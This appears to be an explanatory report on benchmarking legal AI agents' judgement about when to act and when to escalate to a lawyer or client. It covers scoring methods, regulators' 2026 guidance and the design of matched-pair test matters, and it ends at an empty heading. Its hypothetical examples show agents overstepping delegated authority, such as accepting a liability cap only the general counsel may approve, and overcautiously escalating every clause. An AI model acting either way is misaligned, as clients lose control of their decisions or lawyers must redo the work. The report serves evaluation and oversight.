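# Evaluating judgement and escalation by AI agents in legal work

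## What legal AI benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A legal AI agent uses a language model to carry out legal work over many steps, with tools such as search, document reading and drafting. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes agents from plain language models by their planning, memory and use of tools, and describes designs in which a human makes the final decision. Researchers and vendors compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Most legal benchmarks measure whether the work is correct. Lawyers also have to judge who should make a decision, and existing scores provide much less information about that.

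An agent is reviewing a supplier contract for a company. The contract, the emails about the deal and the company's instructions make up the matter, meaning one piece of legal work for a client, with its documents and facts. The file includes a playbook, which sets out the company's negotiating positions and who must approve a departure from them. The supplier wants to cap its liability at three months' fees. Under the playbook, only the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) may approve a cap below twelve months' fees. The agent reads every clause correctly and notes that the cap is low, but accepts it because it judges the contract small and the supplier reliable. The general counsel might well have done the same, but the agent had no authority to accept the term. It should have escalated, which means handing a decision to a responsible human instead of acting on it.

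Whether a benchmark exposes this error depends on the scoring. Evaluators commonly write a rubric, a list of criteria for the work, and give it to an LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's output. If the criteria cover the size of the cap, the clause it appears in and the risk it creates, the agent meets all of them. It loses marks only if the rubric also includes a criterion about approval.

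### From fixed answers to agent tasks

Early legal benchmarks relied on answer keys. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 data sources, covering six types of legal reasoning. In one task, the model must decide whether a contract is governed by the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of movable goods in the United States, or by the common law, which covers contracts for land and services. For example, the model reads that Alice is selling Bob her bike for $50 and must name the body of law that applies. For some tasks the researchers also graded the model's explanation, because a model can reach a correct conclusion without any analysis. They acknowledged that the benchmark's main restriction is that it includes only questions with unambiguous answers and excludes those on which reasonable minds may differ.

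Yes-or-no questions test whether a model remembers a legal rule and applies it correctly, and the answers are easy to score with little dispute. They leave out much of the surrounding legal work, because whoever wrote the question has already identified the issue and often supplied the rule. They also give the model no way to answer that the decision belongs to the general counsel.

As legal benchmarks moved to longer work product, they began to use rubrics. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), from the legal AI company Harvey, argued that multiple-choice questions could not capture the drafting, risk assessment and advice for which lawyers bill. Harvey's research team turned time entries, the records behind lawyers' bills, into tasks and wrote a rubric for each. A response gains points for required content and loses points for faults such as invented material or the wrong tone. The score is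 the net total divided by all the positive points available, so a memo that earns 8 points out of 10 and loses 1 for an invented citation scores 70%. Academic groups also use rubrics. *PLawBench* (2026) has 850 questions in 13 practical scenarios, with about 12,500 rubric items. Its developers chose their LLM grader by comparing three candidates' scores with those of three legal experts.

Unlike an answer key, a rubric can reveal omissions and fabrications in a long document, but it covers only what its writers anticipated. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) review the research on this limitation and note that rubric scoring may miss qualities that experienced evaluators recognise but find hard to list in advance. They also describe a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences the score on each criterion.

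Agent tasks, the most recent format, give the system a whole matter. In May 2026 Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. The agent receives an instruction of about fifty words, like one a partner might give an associate, and a set of files that mixes relevant and irrelevant documents (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). In one task the agent reviews a fictional $458 million acquisition for change-of-control provisions, the contract terms that take effect when a company changes owner. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria on nine issues planted in the files. LAB uses all-pass scoring, in which work passes only if it meets every criterion, on the reasoning that a report with eight of ten risks is materially incomplete and could leave a deal exposed. The rule is severe, and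 *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that the strongest baseline system it tested passed 11.8% of matters.

An agent task can therefore show that a system overlooked a file or failed to reconcile two documents. But the matter consists of a fixed set of documents, and an agent that lacks a fact has no client or partner to ask while it works.

Harvey's extension of LAB to in-house contracting comes closest to the supplier case. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 500 new tasks whose materials include playbooks. In one example, a counterparty has returned a services agreement with another round of edits. The agent must accept the points on which the parties have converged, negotiate those within its authority, reject the clearly unacceptable ones and escalate the rest. This is an advance because evaluators now grade whether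 the agent respects the limits of its delegated authority. Two features weaken it as a test of escalation. First, some instructions already tell the agent to escalate a non-standard term, so they test how well it writes the escalation memo, not whether it would have noticed the need for one. Grupen et al. acknowledge a broader form of this problem, which is that agents are still prompted towards the next step of the negotiation. Second, all-pass scoring gives the same overall result to an agent that exceeded its authority and one that left a date off the issues list, so an evaluator has to examine the individual criteria to tell them apart.

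### Four abilities that correctness can hide

To escalate well, an agent must hand over the decisions that belong to a lawyer or client and make the others itself. The agent in the supplier case fails at the first. Another agent could describe the same contract just as accurately but refer all forty clauses to the general counsel, who would then have to redo the whole review. A rubric that covers only the content of the clauses would pass both agents.

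A second ability is recognising when the answer depends on a missing fact and asking for it before going ahead. Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to respond to an eviction notice but does not say where she lives. Eviction rules in the United States can differ from county to county. If the agent assumes the wrong county, it may state that county's rule correctly and still cause her to miss her deadline. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that members of the public often give vague or incomplete descriptions, so a system has to work out what is missing. Benchmark designers tend to remove this difficulty. LegalBench ties its rule-recall questions to a jurisdiction, and some later benchmarks write the relevant date into the question. This is a sound way to make answers gradable, but it means the agent never has to ask for those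 facts.

Setting priorities means putting the serious issues first and giving each the weight it deserves. The project page for LegalBench V2, a successor to LegalBench, gives the example of a case summary that states the court's holding accurately but buries it beneath two paragraphs of procedural history. The same fault does more harm in a due diligence memo. An agent may describe all nine issues correctly, yet place the one consent that could stop the deal on page eleven, between two routine notice provisions. Rubrics can partly catch this. LAB, for instance, has criteria on severity ratings, but a hurried reader may never reach a correct rating in a table.

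The last ability is choosing, from several legally sound options, one that serves the client. According to the same project page, a contract clause can be technically correct but poorly suited to the client's appetite for risk. Suppose a start-up needs a distribution agreement signed within the week and has said it will accept some risk to get it. The agent drafts an indemnity so protective that the other side's lawyers will spend a month on it. The clause is enforceable and its cross-references work, so a checker looking for legal errors finds none.

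### The dispute over objective items

*LegalBench2* (Guha, September 2026) argues that most legal evaluation wrongly assumes that responses are either right or wrong and that experts agree on which are which. Much legal work, on Guha's account, is continuous (one response is better or worse than another) and contested (experts may reasonably disagree about which is better). He counts LAB among the benchmarks in the older tradition, along with LegalBench, which he led. *LegalBench2* instead ranks responses by the preferences of several attorneys.

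There is also a good case for rubrics. A pass-or-fail criterion gives a documented reason for each mark, and a second grader can apply it to the same work and compare results. Yang and colleagues, who are not advocates of rubrics, credit them with transparency, consistency and a basis for audit. They add that preferences are harder to break down or check once they are combined into a ranking.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 research questions, selected because their answers were objective enough for attorneys to agree on. The best model was fully correct on 42.9% of them. The researchers also tested their LLM grader on 341 rubric items that three attorneys had scored. The grader matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of items, while the attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a majority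 verdict of three is more stable than one attorney's judgement, but they support the claim that a model can apply such criteria about as consistently as lawyers do. They also lend Guha some support, since practising attorneys disagreed on roughly one item in six even though the questions were chosen for their objectivity and the criteria were already written.

The two positions conflict less once we separate the abilities being tested. Whether the agent in the supplier case could accept the cap is a yes-or-no question that the playbook settles, so a pass-or-fail criterion is suitable. Asking a lawyer to choose between two drafts could mislead here, because the lawyer may sensibly prefer one even if both exceed the agent's authority. By contrast, a rubric with a single correct indemnity clause for the start-up would penalise competent work. Setting priorities and asking about missing facts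 fall between these cases. For example, most lawyers would agree that a deal-stopping consent comes first, but fewer would agree on how to rank issues further down the list.

Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that using only objective items limits what their benchmark, one of the more demanding in law, can measure. They exclude strategy, judgement under uncertainty, client counselling, negotiation and drafting choices with no single correct answer. As of mid-2026, the future work they listed included protocols to measure when agents appropriately express uncertainty, ask for clarification or defer to human review.

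### Who builds the benchmarks

Who pays for a benchmark also affects what it leaves out. In the perspective article *There is no free benchmark* (PNAS, July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue that legal AI lacks "legibility", meaning that the public has little information on how well widely used products perform. They identify six choices that shape any benchmark, each of which leaves room for discretion: the task, the data, the evaluation protocol, the measurements, the systems under test and the degree of transparency. When Magesh and colleagues found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of their queries, the company replied that its internal tests showed an error rate of 10%. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the choice of data without seeing the company's questions.

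Guha and his co-authors then consider four kinds of institution that could make these choices, and find that none has the right mix of resources, expertise and incentives.

| Who builds the benchmark | What they bring | What the arrangement costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money and technical skill | Narrow tasks, favourable samples and limited disclosure |
| Law firms and other buyers | Knowledge of real use and access to real data | A focus on their own needs, and a reason to hide results from competitors |
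| Academics | Rigorous protocols and attention to failures | Little sight of real use, few systems tested, and public data that developers can train on |
| Governance bodies | A public mandate and broad coverage | Weak technical capacity and difficulty in assessing subjective quality |

Their recommendation depends on the budget. A well-funded independent body could run everything in-house on private data, as the US standards agency NIST does for facial recognition. With less money, a consortium could divide the work among regulators, academics, law firms and developers, though the law firms might steer it towards their own practice and delay publication. With very little money, a funder could pay for narrow studies, which would leave most of the market unexamined. These should begin with tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer, because those users are the least able to check the output.

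The paper's statement that no public benchmark exists for tasks such as redlining contracts is out of date. PNAS accepted the paper in October 2025, and Harvey has since released LAB. The institutional argument still applies to LAB, because Harvey is a vendor, recently valued at $11 billion according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). Open release lets outsiders inspect the rubrics, which answers part of the objection, but it also lets developers train on them, and Harvey presents the criteria as usable reward signals for training. Drozdov and colleagues, at the evaluation company Vals AI, by contrast published five questions and withheld 408, which protects the test but means readers must take its contents largely on trust. Vendors' tests of their own products deserve the most caution. Thomson Reuters (2026), for example, says that attorneys preferred its CoCounsel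 Legal system to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the 50 tasks in its own benchmark.

The critics are also a small, connected group. Guha led LegalBench and the PNAS perspective and wrote the case for LegalBench2. Julian Nyarko is an author of LegalBench, *JudgmentBench* and the perspective. *JudgmentBench* draws its tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench and has a Harvey employee among its authors. These connections don't refute the critics' arguments, but they make agreement among the papers weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

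Of the groups in the table, buyers are best placed to evaluate escalation. Each company decides who may approve a liability cap and records the rule in a playbook that outsiders rarely see. A vendor or an academic can invent a realistic playbook and test whether an agent follows it, but only the company can tell whether the approval rules in the test match the ones its own lawyers work under.

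## Deciding which decisions an agent must hand to a lawyer

Before writing any test of escalation, an evaluator needs a written standard that sets out which decisions the agent may make, which it must hand over, to whom and by when. The standard supplies the reference label for each test item, meaning the decision the evaluators treat as right. In the supplier case, accepting the low cap was an error only because of the playbook. Without the playbook, one lawyer might call the agent's choice sensible and another might call it reckless, and they would have no way to settle the disagreement.

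An evaluator who starts with the tests, before setting a standard, has to decide afterwards whether the agent was right to act, and the outcome can bias that decision. If the supplier went on to perform well, accepting the low cap would look like good judgement. The standard must also list what the agent may decide alone. Otherwise evaluators cannot identify needless escalations, where the agent hands over a decision it should have made itself.

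Law firms already face this problem with human staff. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, addresses it in *Effective supervision*, guidance it updated in June 2026. The SRA tells firms that delegation must be clear and must not rest on assumptions by either side. It also suggests that firms set out standing processes in a form that supervisors and staff can both consult, so that everyone knows the limits of delegated authority.

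### Two reasons to escalate

An agent may hand a decision to a lawyer because the agent could well be wrong, which is called uncertainty-based escalation. Suppose a landlord asks whether it can end a lease by email. The lease requires "written notice", and courts in that state disagree on whether an email qualifies. If the agent relies on the cases that accept email and sends the notice, the landlord may find months later that the lease never ended. The agent should escalate this question to a lawyer who knows the local case law.

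Authority-based escalation applies when the decision belongs to someone else, even if the agent's answer would be right. Suppose a manufacturer is suing a former distributor for $200,000 in unpaid invoices, and the distributor offers $150,000. The agent estimates that a trial would bring in about $120,000 after costs, so the offer looks good. The manufacturer may still refuse it, perhaps because it wants a public judgment that will deter other distributors, so the agent has to pass the offer on.

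A more accurate agent has less need to escalate decisions because of uncertainty, but it gains no authority to make decisions that belong to the client. Imagine a file with 40 decisions, of which six involve points the agent may get wrong and another three belong to the client. A better model might cut the six to one, and a perfect model would cut them to zero, but the three would still belong to the client. An agent that escalated only when its chance of error exceeded 5% would escalate none of the three once it was accurate enough to fall below that threshold on each. Evaluators therefore cannot treat confidence as a substitute for authority, and they should record which reason for escalation applies to each test item.

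The reason for handing over a decision also determines who should receive it. A doubtful point of law should go to someone who knows more law than the agent, but a settlement offer should go to the person entitled to accept it, even if that person knows much less law.

### Decisions that belong to the client

In the United States, the starting point is the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state has adopted its own version. Under Rule 1.2(a), reproduced in the association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), the lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the work and whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides what to plead, whether to waive a jury trial and whether to testify. The lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue the client's objectives,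 but may take steps the client has impliedly authorised.

An escalation standard depends largely on the distinction between objectives and means. According to an article from the State Bar of Michigan, the lawyer has authority over discovery and the choice of motions and witnesses, unless these affect the client's overall objectives. The same tactical choice can therefore belong to the lawyer in one matter and the client in another. In the start-up's distribution agreement, the wording of an indemnity is normally a question of means, but it becomes a question for the client if a more protective draft would delay the signing.

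A fixed list of client decisions will miss some. New Hampshire left the model rule's sentences on settlement and criminal pleas out of its own version. The note in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2. Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority* explains that those decisions belong to the client but are "by no means exclusive", since others will depend on the facts. An evaluator can name settlement as a trigger for escalation, but also needs a general trigger for any choice that would change the client's goals.

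### The duties to communicate and to supervise

Clients can decide only on matters they know about. In Massachusetts, the official comment to *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority* states that the client must decide whether to settle, and cites Rule 1.4 for the lawyer's duty to communicate about that decision. If an agent turns down a settlement offer in an email thread that no lawyer reads, the lawyer has failed in that duty without knowing there was an offer. The standard should therefore require the agent to report every offer, including those it considers hopeless.

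Rule 5.1 covers the responsibilities of managing and supervising lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers their responsibility for nonlawyer assistants. In July 2024 the American Bar Association applied these and other existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion's list of duties, as quoted by the law firm Akerman, includes supervising "employees and agents". "Agents" here means people acting for the lawyer, and Akerman notes that AI agents became prominent only after the opinion.

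Solicitors in England and Wales have equivalent duties under the SRA's code of conduct. Paragraph 3.5 makes them accountable for work done through the people they supervise and requires them to supervise effectively. Paragraph 3.6 requires them to ensure those people are competent. According to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), the Court of Appeal held in *Mazur* in March 2026 that people without a licence to conduct litigation may lawfully carry out litigation tasks under the direction, management, supervision and control of someone who has one.

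The SRA's guidance illustrates the division of work with a fictional personal injury firm. The firm's unauthorised staff may draft letters of instruction to medical experts and summarise the experts' reports, but only the solicitor decides whether a report is adequate and whether it supports or undermines the claim. An evaluator could use this example almost unchanged for an agent, because it separates preparing a decision from making it.

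### What regulators said about agents in 2026

Several regulators have now addressed agents as well as chat tools. In February the Oregon State Bar issued Formal Opinion 2026-208, on agents that deal with prospective clients on a firm's website. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that the bar allows such agents with qualifications. Lawyers must monitor the agent so that it does not appear to create a lawyer–client relationship, promise services that the firm cannot deliver or guarantee results. These are mostly limits on the agent's authority, so it should not guarantee the result of a case even if it could predict that result correctly.

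The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers agents at the request of the California Supreme Court, gives the fullest treatment of which decisions need a lawyer. It tells lawyers not to let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer. It also rules out agents that file documents or communicate with a court on their own. The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026), in effect since 18 May for barristers in England and Wales, rates agents as likely to be high risk for most work and advises "absolute caution". It accepts automating some low-risk administration, such as emails reminding clients about appointments or missing documents.

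By early August the Alabama State Bar had issued Formal Opinion 2026-01, which extends to emerging agentic tools. The opinion creates no new obligations, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). On 17 August the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). The notice deals mainly with false citations and client confidentiality and has no separate rules for agents, but it states that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for its output.

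The binding sources are the conduct rules that each state has adopted, the SRA's codes, the Bar Standards Board's Handbook and court decisions such as *Mazur*. The 2026 documents are advice on how to apply them, but following that advice is not optional in practice. The SRA warns that lawyers who do not have proper regard to its notice risk disciplinary action, and where the California guidance uses "must", it is usually interpreting a binding rule. California may also change its rules. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* describes a proposal to extend Rule 5.3 expressly to nonlawyer staff's use of technology such as AI.

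### A worked standard for contract negotiation

Professional rules leave each company to divide its authority as the client among its managers and lawyers, which it does through its playbook and approval limits. In LawFuel's *Legal AI Agents Need Matter-Specific Authority Budgets* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky proposes giving each agent an "authority budget" for each matter, which is the most it may do without human approval. For example, an agent might prepare a court filing, but a person would submit it. The opinion piece reports no test results, but its proposal gives an evaluator a definite limit to write down.

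The evaluator derives the standard by listing the decisions that arise in the work and first removing those that professional rules reserve for the client or a lawyer. The playbook then determines which of the remaining decisions the agent may make. It can narrow the agent's authority further but cannot give the agent decisions that the professional rules reserve. A client can also withdraw the agent's authority altogether, since the State Bar of California tells lawyers to follow client instructions that restrict the use of AI. Finally, the evaluator adds triggers for uncertainty and a time limit for each escalation.

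The table illustrates this method for the company in the supplier case. No regulator prescribes it. Privilege is the legal protection for confidential communications between lawyer and client, and a limitation deadline is the last date for bringing a claim.

| Type of issue | Who may decide | What triggers escalation | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap of at least twelve months' fees | Agent | Nothing; the agent records its choice | No one | Not applicable |
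| Liability cap below twelve months' fees | General counsel | The supplier proposes it | General counsel | Before any reply on the cap |
| Term missing from the playbook | Company lawyer | The agent finds no matching position | Company lawyer | Before the next draft goes out |
| Unclear clause or unsettled law | Company lawyer | Sources conflict or a document is missing | Company lawyer | Before anyone relies on the answer |
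| Offer to settle a dispute, or a change in the purpose of the deal | Executive with authority over the deal | The offer or request arrives | Company lawyer, who takes it to the executive | The same day, and before any offer lapses |
| Conflict of interest | General counsel | For example, the manager running the deal owns shares in the supplier | General counsel, bypassing that manager | At once; the agent stops work |
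| Possible loss of privilege | Company lawyer | The next step would send legal advice outside the company | Company lawyer | Before sending, or at once if it has already gone |
| Limitation deadline | Company lawyer | The file suggests a claim that may soon expire | Company lawyer | The same day, with the date and how the agent calculated it |
| Conflicting instructions | General counsel | A manager's email contradicts the playbook | General counsel | Before acting on either |

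The time limits depend on whether a lawyer can still change the result. A company can often renegotiate a badly worded clause before signature, but the loss of privilege may be permanent, according to the SRA's warning notice. The notice cites a 2026 tribunal decision that treated entering client letters into an open AI tool such as ChatGPT as placing them in the public domain. Deadlines also need an early warning. The SRA advises supervised staff to raise issues in good time and to make clear when a matter is urgent, so an accurate note that reaches the lawyer an hour before a claim expires would fall short.

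The standard should also state what the agent may do while it waits for the lawyer. After referring the cap, it can continue reviewing the other clauses and draft a reply, as long as it sends nothing that commits the company. A conflict of interest is different because further work could do harm. For instance, if the agent keeps sending the shareholding manager its notes on the company's fallback positions, it may help the supplier.

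The row for terms missing from the playbook needs careful wording. The SRA suggests that firms can direct routine work through a set process if staff must refer any "non-standard issues" to a supervisor. Two graders marking an agent may disagree on what that phrase covers, even though experienced people may agree. The criterion "The playbook contains no position on this type of term" is narrower and easier to check, and evaluators can build test items from it.

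### How much an agent may settle alone

The first row of the table lets the agent accept a standard cap without asking anyone. Whether a lawyer can properly allow this is unsettled, because the rules on delegation assume that the assistant is a person. Regulators have not agreed on how to classify an agent. According to NWSidebar, the Oregon State Bar applies Rule 5.3 to the company that provides the agent and does not treat the agent as an assistant. The State Bar of California bases the duty to supervise technological agents on the lawyer's duty of competence. The Bar Standards Board classifies the use of AI as outsourcing.

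On the stricter reading, the agent may prepare every decision but may not make any that has legal substance. The State Bar of California supports this most directly, since it makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all "outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". It also requires safeguards and human review before an agent sends client information outside the firm. Under this reading, the agent could recommend accepting the standard cap, but a lawyer would have to approve it before the reply went to the supplier. The drawback is that the lawyer must review again decisions the playbook has already made. The Daily Journal article objects that this conflicts with the nature of an agent, which receives an objective and works towards it without a prompt at each step.

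The more permissive reading starts from the SRA's guidance on supervision. Under that guidance, some tasks need approval in advance, routine ones need less control, and a solicitor can direct work through a written process that escalates exceptions. If that approach extends to agents, a solicitor could let an agent accept standard caps while remaining accountable for the results. A commentary in the National Law Review similarly argues that lawyers should move from checking each step to being "at-the-helm", with the agent's autonomy kept within bounds.

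The SRA wrote that guidance for human staff, however, and in its short passage on AI it calls for appropriate human review without mentioning agents. *Mazur* likewise concerned unauthorised people. The analogy is easier to defend for an ordinary supply contract than for litigation, where the law restricts who may take responsibility for the work. It also depends on the agent noticing when an issue is no longer routine, which a firm cannot take for granted. Even people can fail to do this. In the SRA's fictional case of a claims firm, some paralegals followed a process map without regard to the information they received, and the firm was fined £30,000 and had to retrain them on when to escalate.

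The stricter reading is the safer default until tests show that an agent reliably recognises exceptions. Those results would not settle how much human review is justified. Until then, an evaluator can give each routine item two reference labels, one for an agent that may finalise the decision and one for an agent that may only propose it. Decisions such as settlement need only one label, because the agent must hand them over on either reading.

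## Building test matters that call for a decision to act or escalate

Once the standard exists, the evaluator needs test matters in which the decisions it covers come up during ordinary work. To build one, the evaluator assembles the documents, instructions and a playbook, places decision points in them, sets the right action at each point and asks other lawyers to check the result. A decision point is any place where the agent must either act or hand the decision over. The evaluator plants only some of these. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) models every tool call, response or committed change as including a choice not to ask for guidance. On that model, an agent marking up a forty-clause contract makes dozens of these choices.

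### Harvey's in-house contracting tasks

The 500 contracting tasks that Harvey added to LAB in June 2026 are the closest published model for such test matters. Each task starts partway through a negotiation. Grupen and colleagues give the agent the contract, a playbook and other guidance, and scatter the background to the deal across emails, earlier drafts and internal memos. They also give it a short instruction to produce the next document, such as a first draft, a redline (a marked-up contract showing proposed changes), a list of open issues or an escalation memo. The rubrics cover which edits the agent should make and avoid, and how it should present acceptances, concessions and escalations.

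In the example services agreement, the other side's new demands include higher service credits (refunds for poor performance), a right to terminate after a single month of missed service levels, a 50% early-termination fee and a move to Delaware law. The agent should accept the general indemnity caps, keep negotiating the service credits, reject the single-month termination right and escalate governing law. It then produces a redline for the other side and an internal issues list showing what is closed, what is open and what needs escalation. Asking for both documents is a good design choice because a grader can compare them and catch, for example, an agent that lists governing law for escalation but has already conceded it by accepting Delaware law in the redline.

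Published scores provide limited evidence. Harvey's post on Tenet, a model it trained for legal work, reports results on 50 contracting tasks kept out of training. Tenet completed 20% more of them than Kimi K3, the open-weight model Harvey started from, a gain of 2 percentage points. Those figures imply a rise from about 10% to about 12%, or one extra task in 50. Harvey ran every test itself, and an all-pass rate does not show how many of the failures involved escalation.

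Harvey also sells a product that does the kind of work these tasks measure, so it has a commercial interest in how the benchmark defines good playbook work. Anthropic's *Legal AI platform* page advertises the product as a way to run any agreement against a playbook and get a redline in minutes.

### From a file of documents to decision points

Real files are the best starting material. For LAB's original tasks, Grupen and colleagues started with client matters that practising lawyers had handled, then broke them into the pieces a partner would delegate to an associate. A company can do the same with its closed contracts, after changing the names and figures. It should keep the superseded drafts and routine emails, since the agent will have to sort through similar material in practice.

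The playbook needs positions specific enough to settle disagreements. The *MSA Playbook Sample* from Ironclad, a contract software vendor, accepts Delaware, New York or Texas law, gives preferred wording and describes when to use a fallback. For an escalation test, each entry should also name an approver. For example, the designer might add that only the company lawyer may agree to English law.

The designer then marks the decision points already in the file and plants others to cover the rest of the standard. The supplier contract could include these four:

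| Supplier's change | What settles the point | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Payment within 45 days instead of 60 | An email in which both sides agreed to 45 days | Accept |
| Service credits cut from 10% to 5% | The playbook lets the agent settle between 7% and 10% | Keep negotiating |
| A right to train the supplier's products on company data | The playbook rules it out | Reject |
| A liability cap below twelve months' fees | Only the general counsel may approve it | Escalate |

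A test needs points that call for rejection as well as acceptance. If every point within the agent's authority called for acceptance, an agent that agreed to anything it did not escalate would look competent. Agents may also handle the two kinds of point very differently. The data company micro1 and the law firm Crosby, which made the contract negotiation test RedlineBench, report that models met 80–99% of the criteria that called for accepting the other side's edit but only 6–50% of those that called for rejecting it. The gap appeared in all three scenarios, only one of which included an instruction that the agent must win the deal.

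For each point, the designer records the right action, the recipient of any escalation, the deadline and the passage that establishes the answer. Without such a passage, the recorded answer is a matter of opinion. Grupen and colleagues say that governing law is escalated because it remains "high-friction", but graders could disagree about that term as easily as about "non-standard issues".

Next, lawyers who did not write the matter should receive the files and the standard without the labels, and mark each point where they would act or escalate. They should also list decision points the designer missed. Harvey used a similar check for an earlier contract benchmark. Contracted attorneys and Harvey's software answered the same questions. Harvey's own legal researchers then resolved the disagreements and sampled answers on which the attorneys and the software agreed, in case both had misunderstood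 the contract. For a test of escalation, someone outside the vendor should make the final decision. If the lawyers disagree because a document is unclear, the designer can rewrite it. Lasting disagreement between competent lawyers needs separate treatment.

### The same contract on either side of the limit

A matched pair is two versions of a matter that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right action changes. Suppose the supplier charges $20,000 a month. Under the playbook, the agent may accept a liability cap of at least twelve months' fees, or $240,000.

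| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee in the order form | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Lowest cap the agent may accept | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Supplier's proposed cap | $240,000, or twelve months | $220,000, or eleven months |
| Right action | Accept the cap and record the choice | Ask the general counsel before replying on the cap |
| Likely error | Needless escalation | Missed escalation: the agent acts when it should hand over |

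The two files are otherwise identical. The $20,000 difference barely changes the company's risk, so an agent that relies on a general sense of danger has little reason to treat them differently. An agent that applies the approval limit will accept one cap and refer the other.

An agent that always escalates gets Version B right and Version A wrong. Across 20 such pairs, it scores 50% on individual items but gets no complete pair right. An agent that never escalates gets the same scores because it gets Version A right and Version B wrong. Even an agent that chose at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

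*Deny Without Disabling* (2026), on multi-agent systems that handle restricted information, expresses this rule as C = (1 − D)A. D is 1 if the agent carries out the prohibited action, A is 1 if it completes the permitted action, and each is otherwise 0. C is 1 only when the agent gets both right. The evaluator must calculate C for each pair before averaging. Suppose an agent escalates both caps in ten pairs and accepts both in another ten. D and A each average 0.5, and putting those averages into the formula would give 0.25, even though C is 0 for every pair.

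The best evidence that ordinary scores can hide this failure comes from outside law. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about everyday tasks such as editing files and calendars. Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looked only for certain words and phrases. The rule agreed with the human labels on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. The models' behaviour moved in the intended direction in 45.8–70.8% of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule as a deliberate counterexample after seeing the scenarios, so the result shows that agreement scores can mislead but does not estimate how agents behave.

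A pair of test matters is easy to spoil by changing more than one thing between them. Of the 24 DelegationBench pairs meant to vary only the stakes or whether an action could be undone, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally removed those 13 pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 41.7 percentage points to 12.0, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 grew to 100. A legal pair that compares a twelve-month cap with a three-month cap has the same flaw, because the three-month cap is both outside the agent's authority and a much worse deal.

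One remedy is to keep the contract the same and change the agent's authority. In a pair of scenarios from *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), a business owner asks a consultant for one extra hour of review. In one version the consultant may approve up to two hours, and so should approve the request. In the other the consultant may not approve any, and should refer it to the agency lead. For the supplier contract, the evaluator could keep the cap at $220,000 in both versions and change the agent's authority by lowering the playbook's minimum from twelve months' fees to eleven in one of them.

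### How many points should need escalation

Published benchmarks give little guidance on what proportion of test decisions should require escalation. Grupen and colleagues do not say how many decisions in their 500 tasks require it, and Pochampally warns that invented scenarios cannot show how often such situations occur. A company can find its own rate by counting how many of the other side's changes in, say, fifty closed contracts needed approval under the current playbook.

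The proportion of decisions that need escalation can greatly change how good the same agent looks. Suppose an agent escalates 90% of the decisions it should and needlessly escalates 10% of the others. The table compares a balanced test with one in which only 5% of decisions need escalation, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Out of 400 decisions | Balanced test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that need escalation | 200 | 20 |
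| Correct escalations | 180 | 18 |
| Needless escalations | 20 | 38 |
| Share of escalations that were needed | 90% | 32% |
| Accuracy of an agent that never escalates | 50% | 95% |

A balanced test efficiently shows whether the agent can tell decisions it should make itself from those it should escalate, but it would badly mislead a general counsel about how many unnecessary questions to expect. A realistic test gives a better idea of the workload but contains few escalation points. If 5% of decisions call for escalation, an evaluator needs 2,000 decisions to observe 100 escalation points. The practical solution is to build both tests and report their results separately, using matched pairs for the balanced test and whole contracts for the realistic one, including some contracts that need no escalation.

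The importance of an issue should also vary independently of the agent's authority to decide it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) sorts the issues in a contract markup into those that could stop the deal, those that need clarification and minor ones such as notice formalities. If every issue the agent had to escalate could stop the deal, it could pass the test by referring whatever looked serious. The designer should therefore include an alarming clause that the playbook allows the agent to accept, such as an uncapped indemnity on approved terms. The file also needs a clause that looks minor but that the agent must refer, such as a change of notice address to a country for which the playbook requires approval.

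### What the agent knows and whom it can ask

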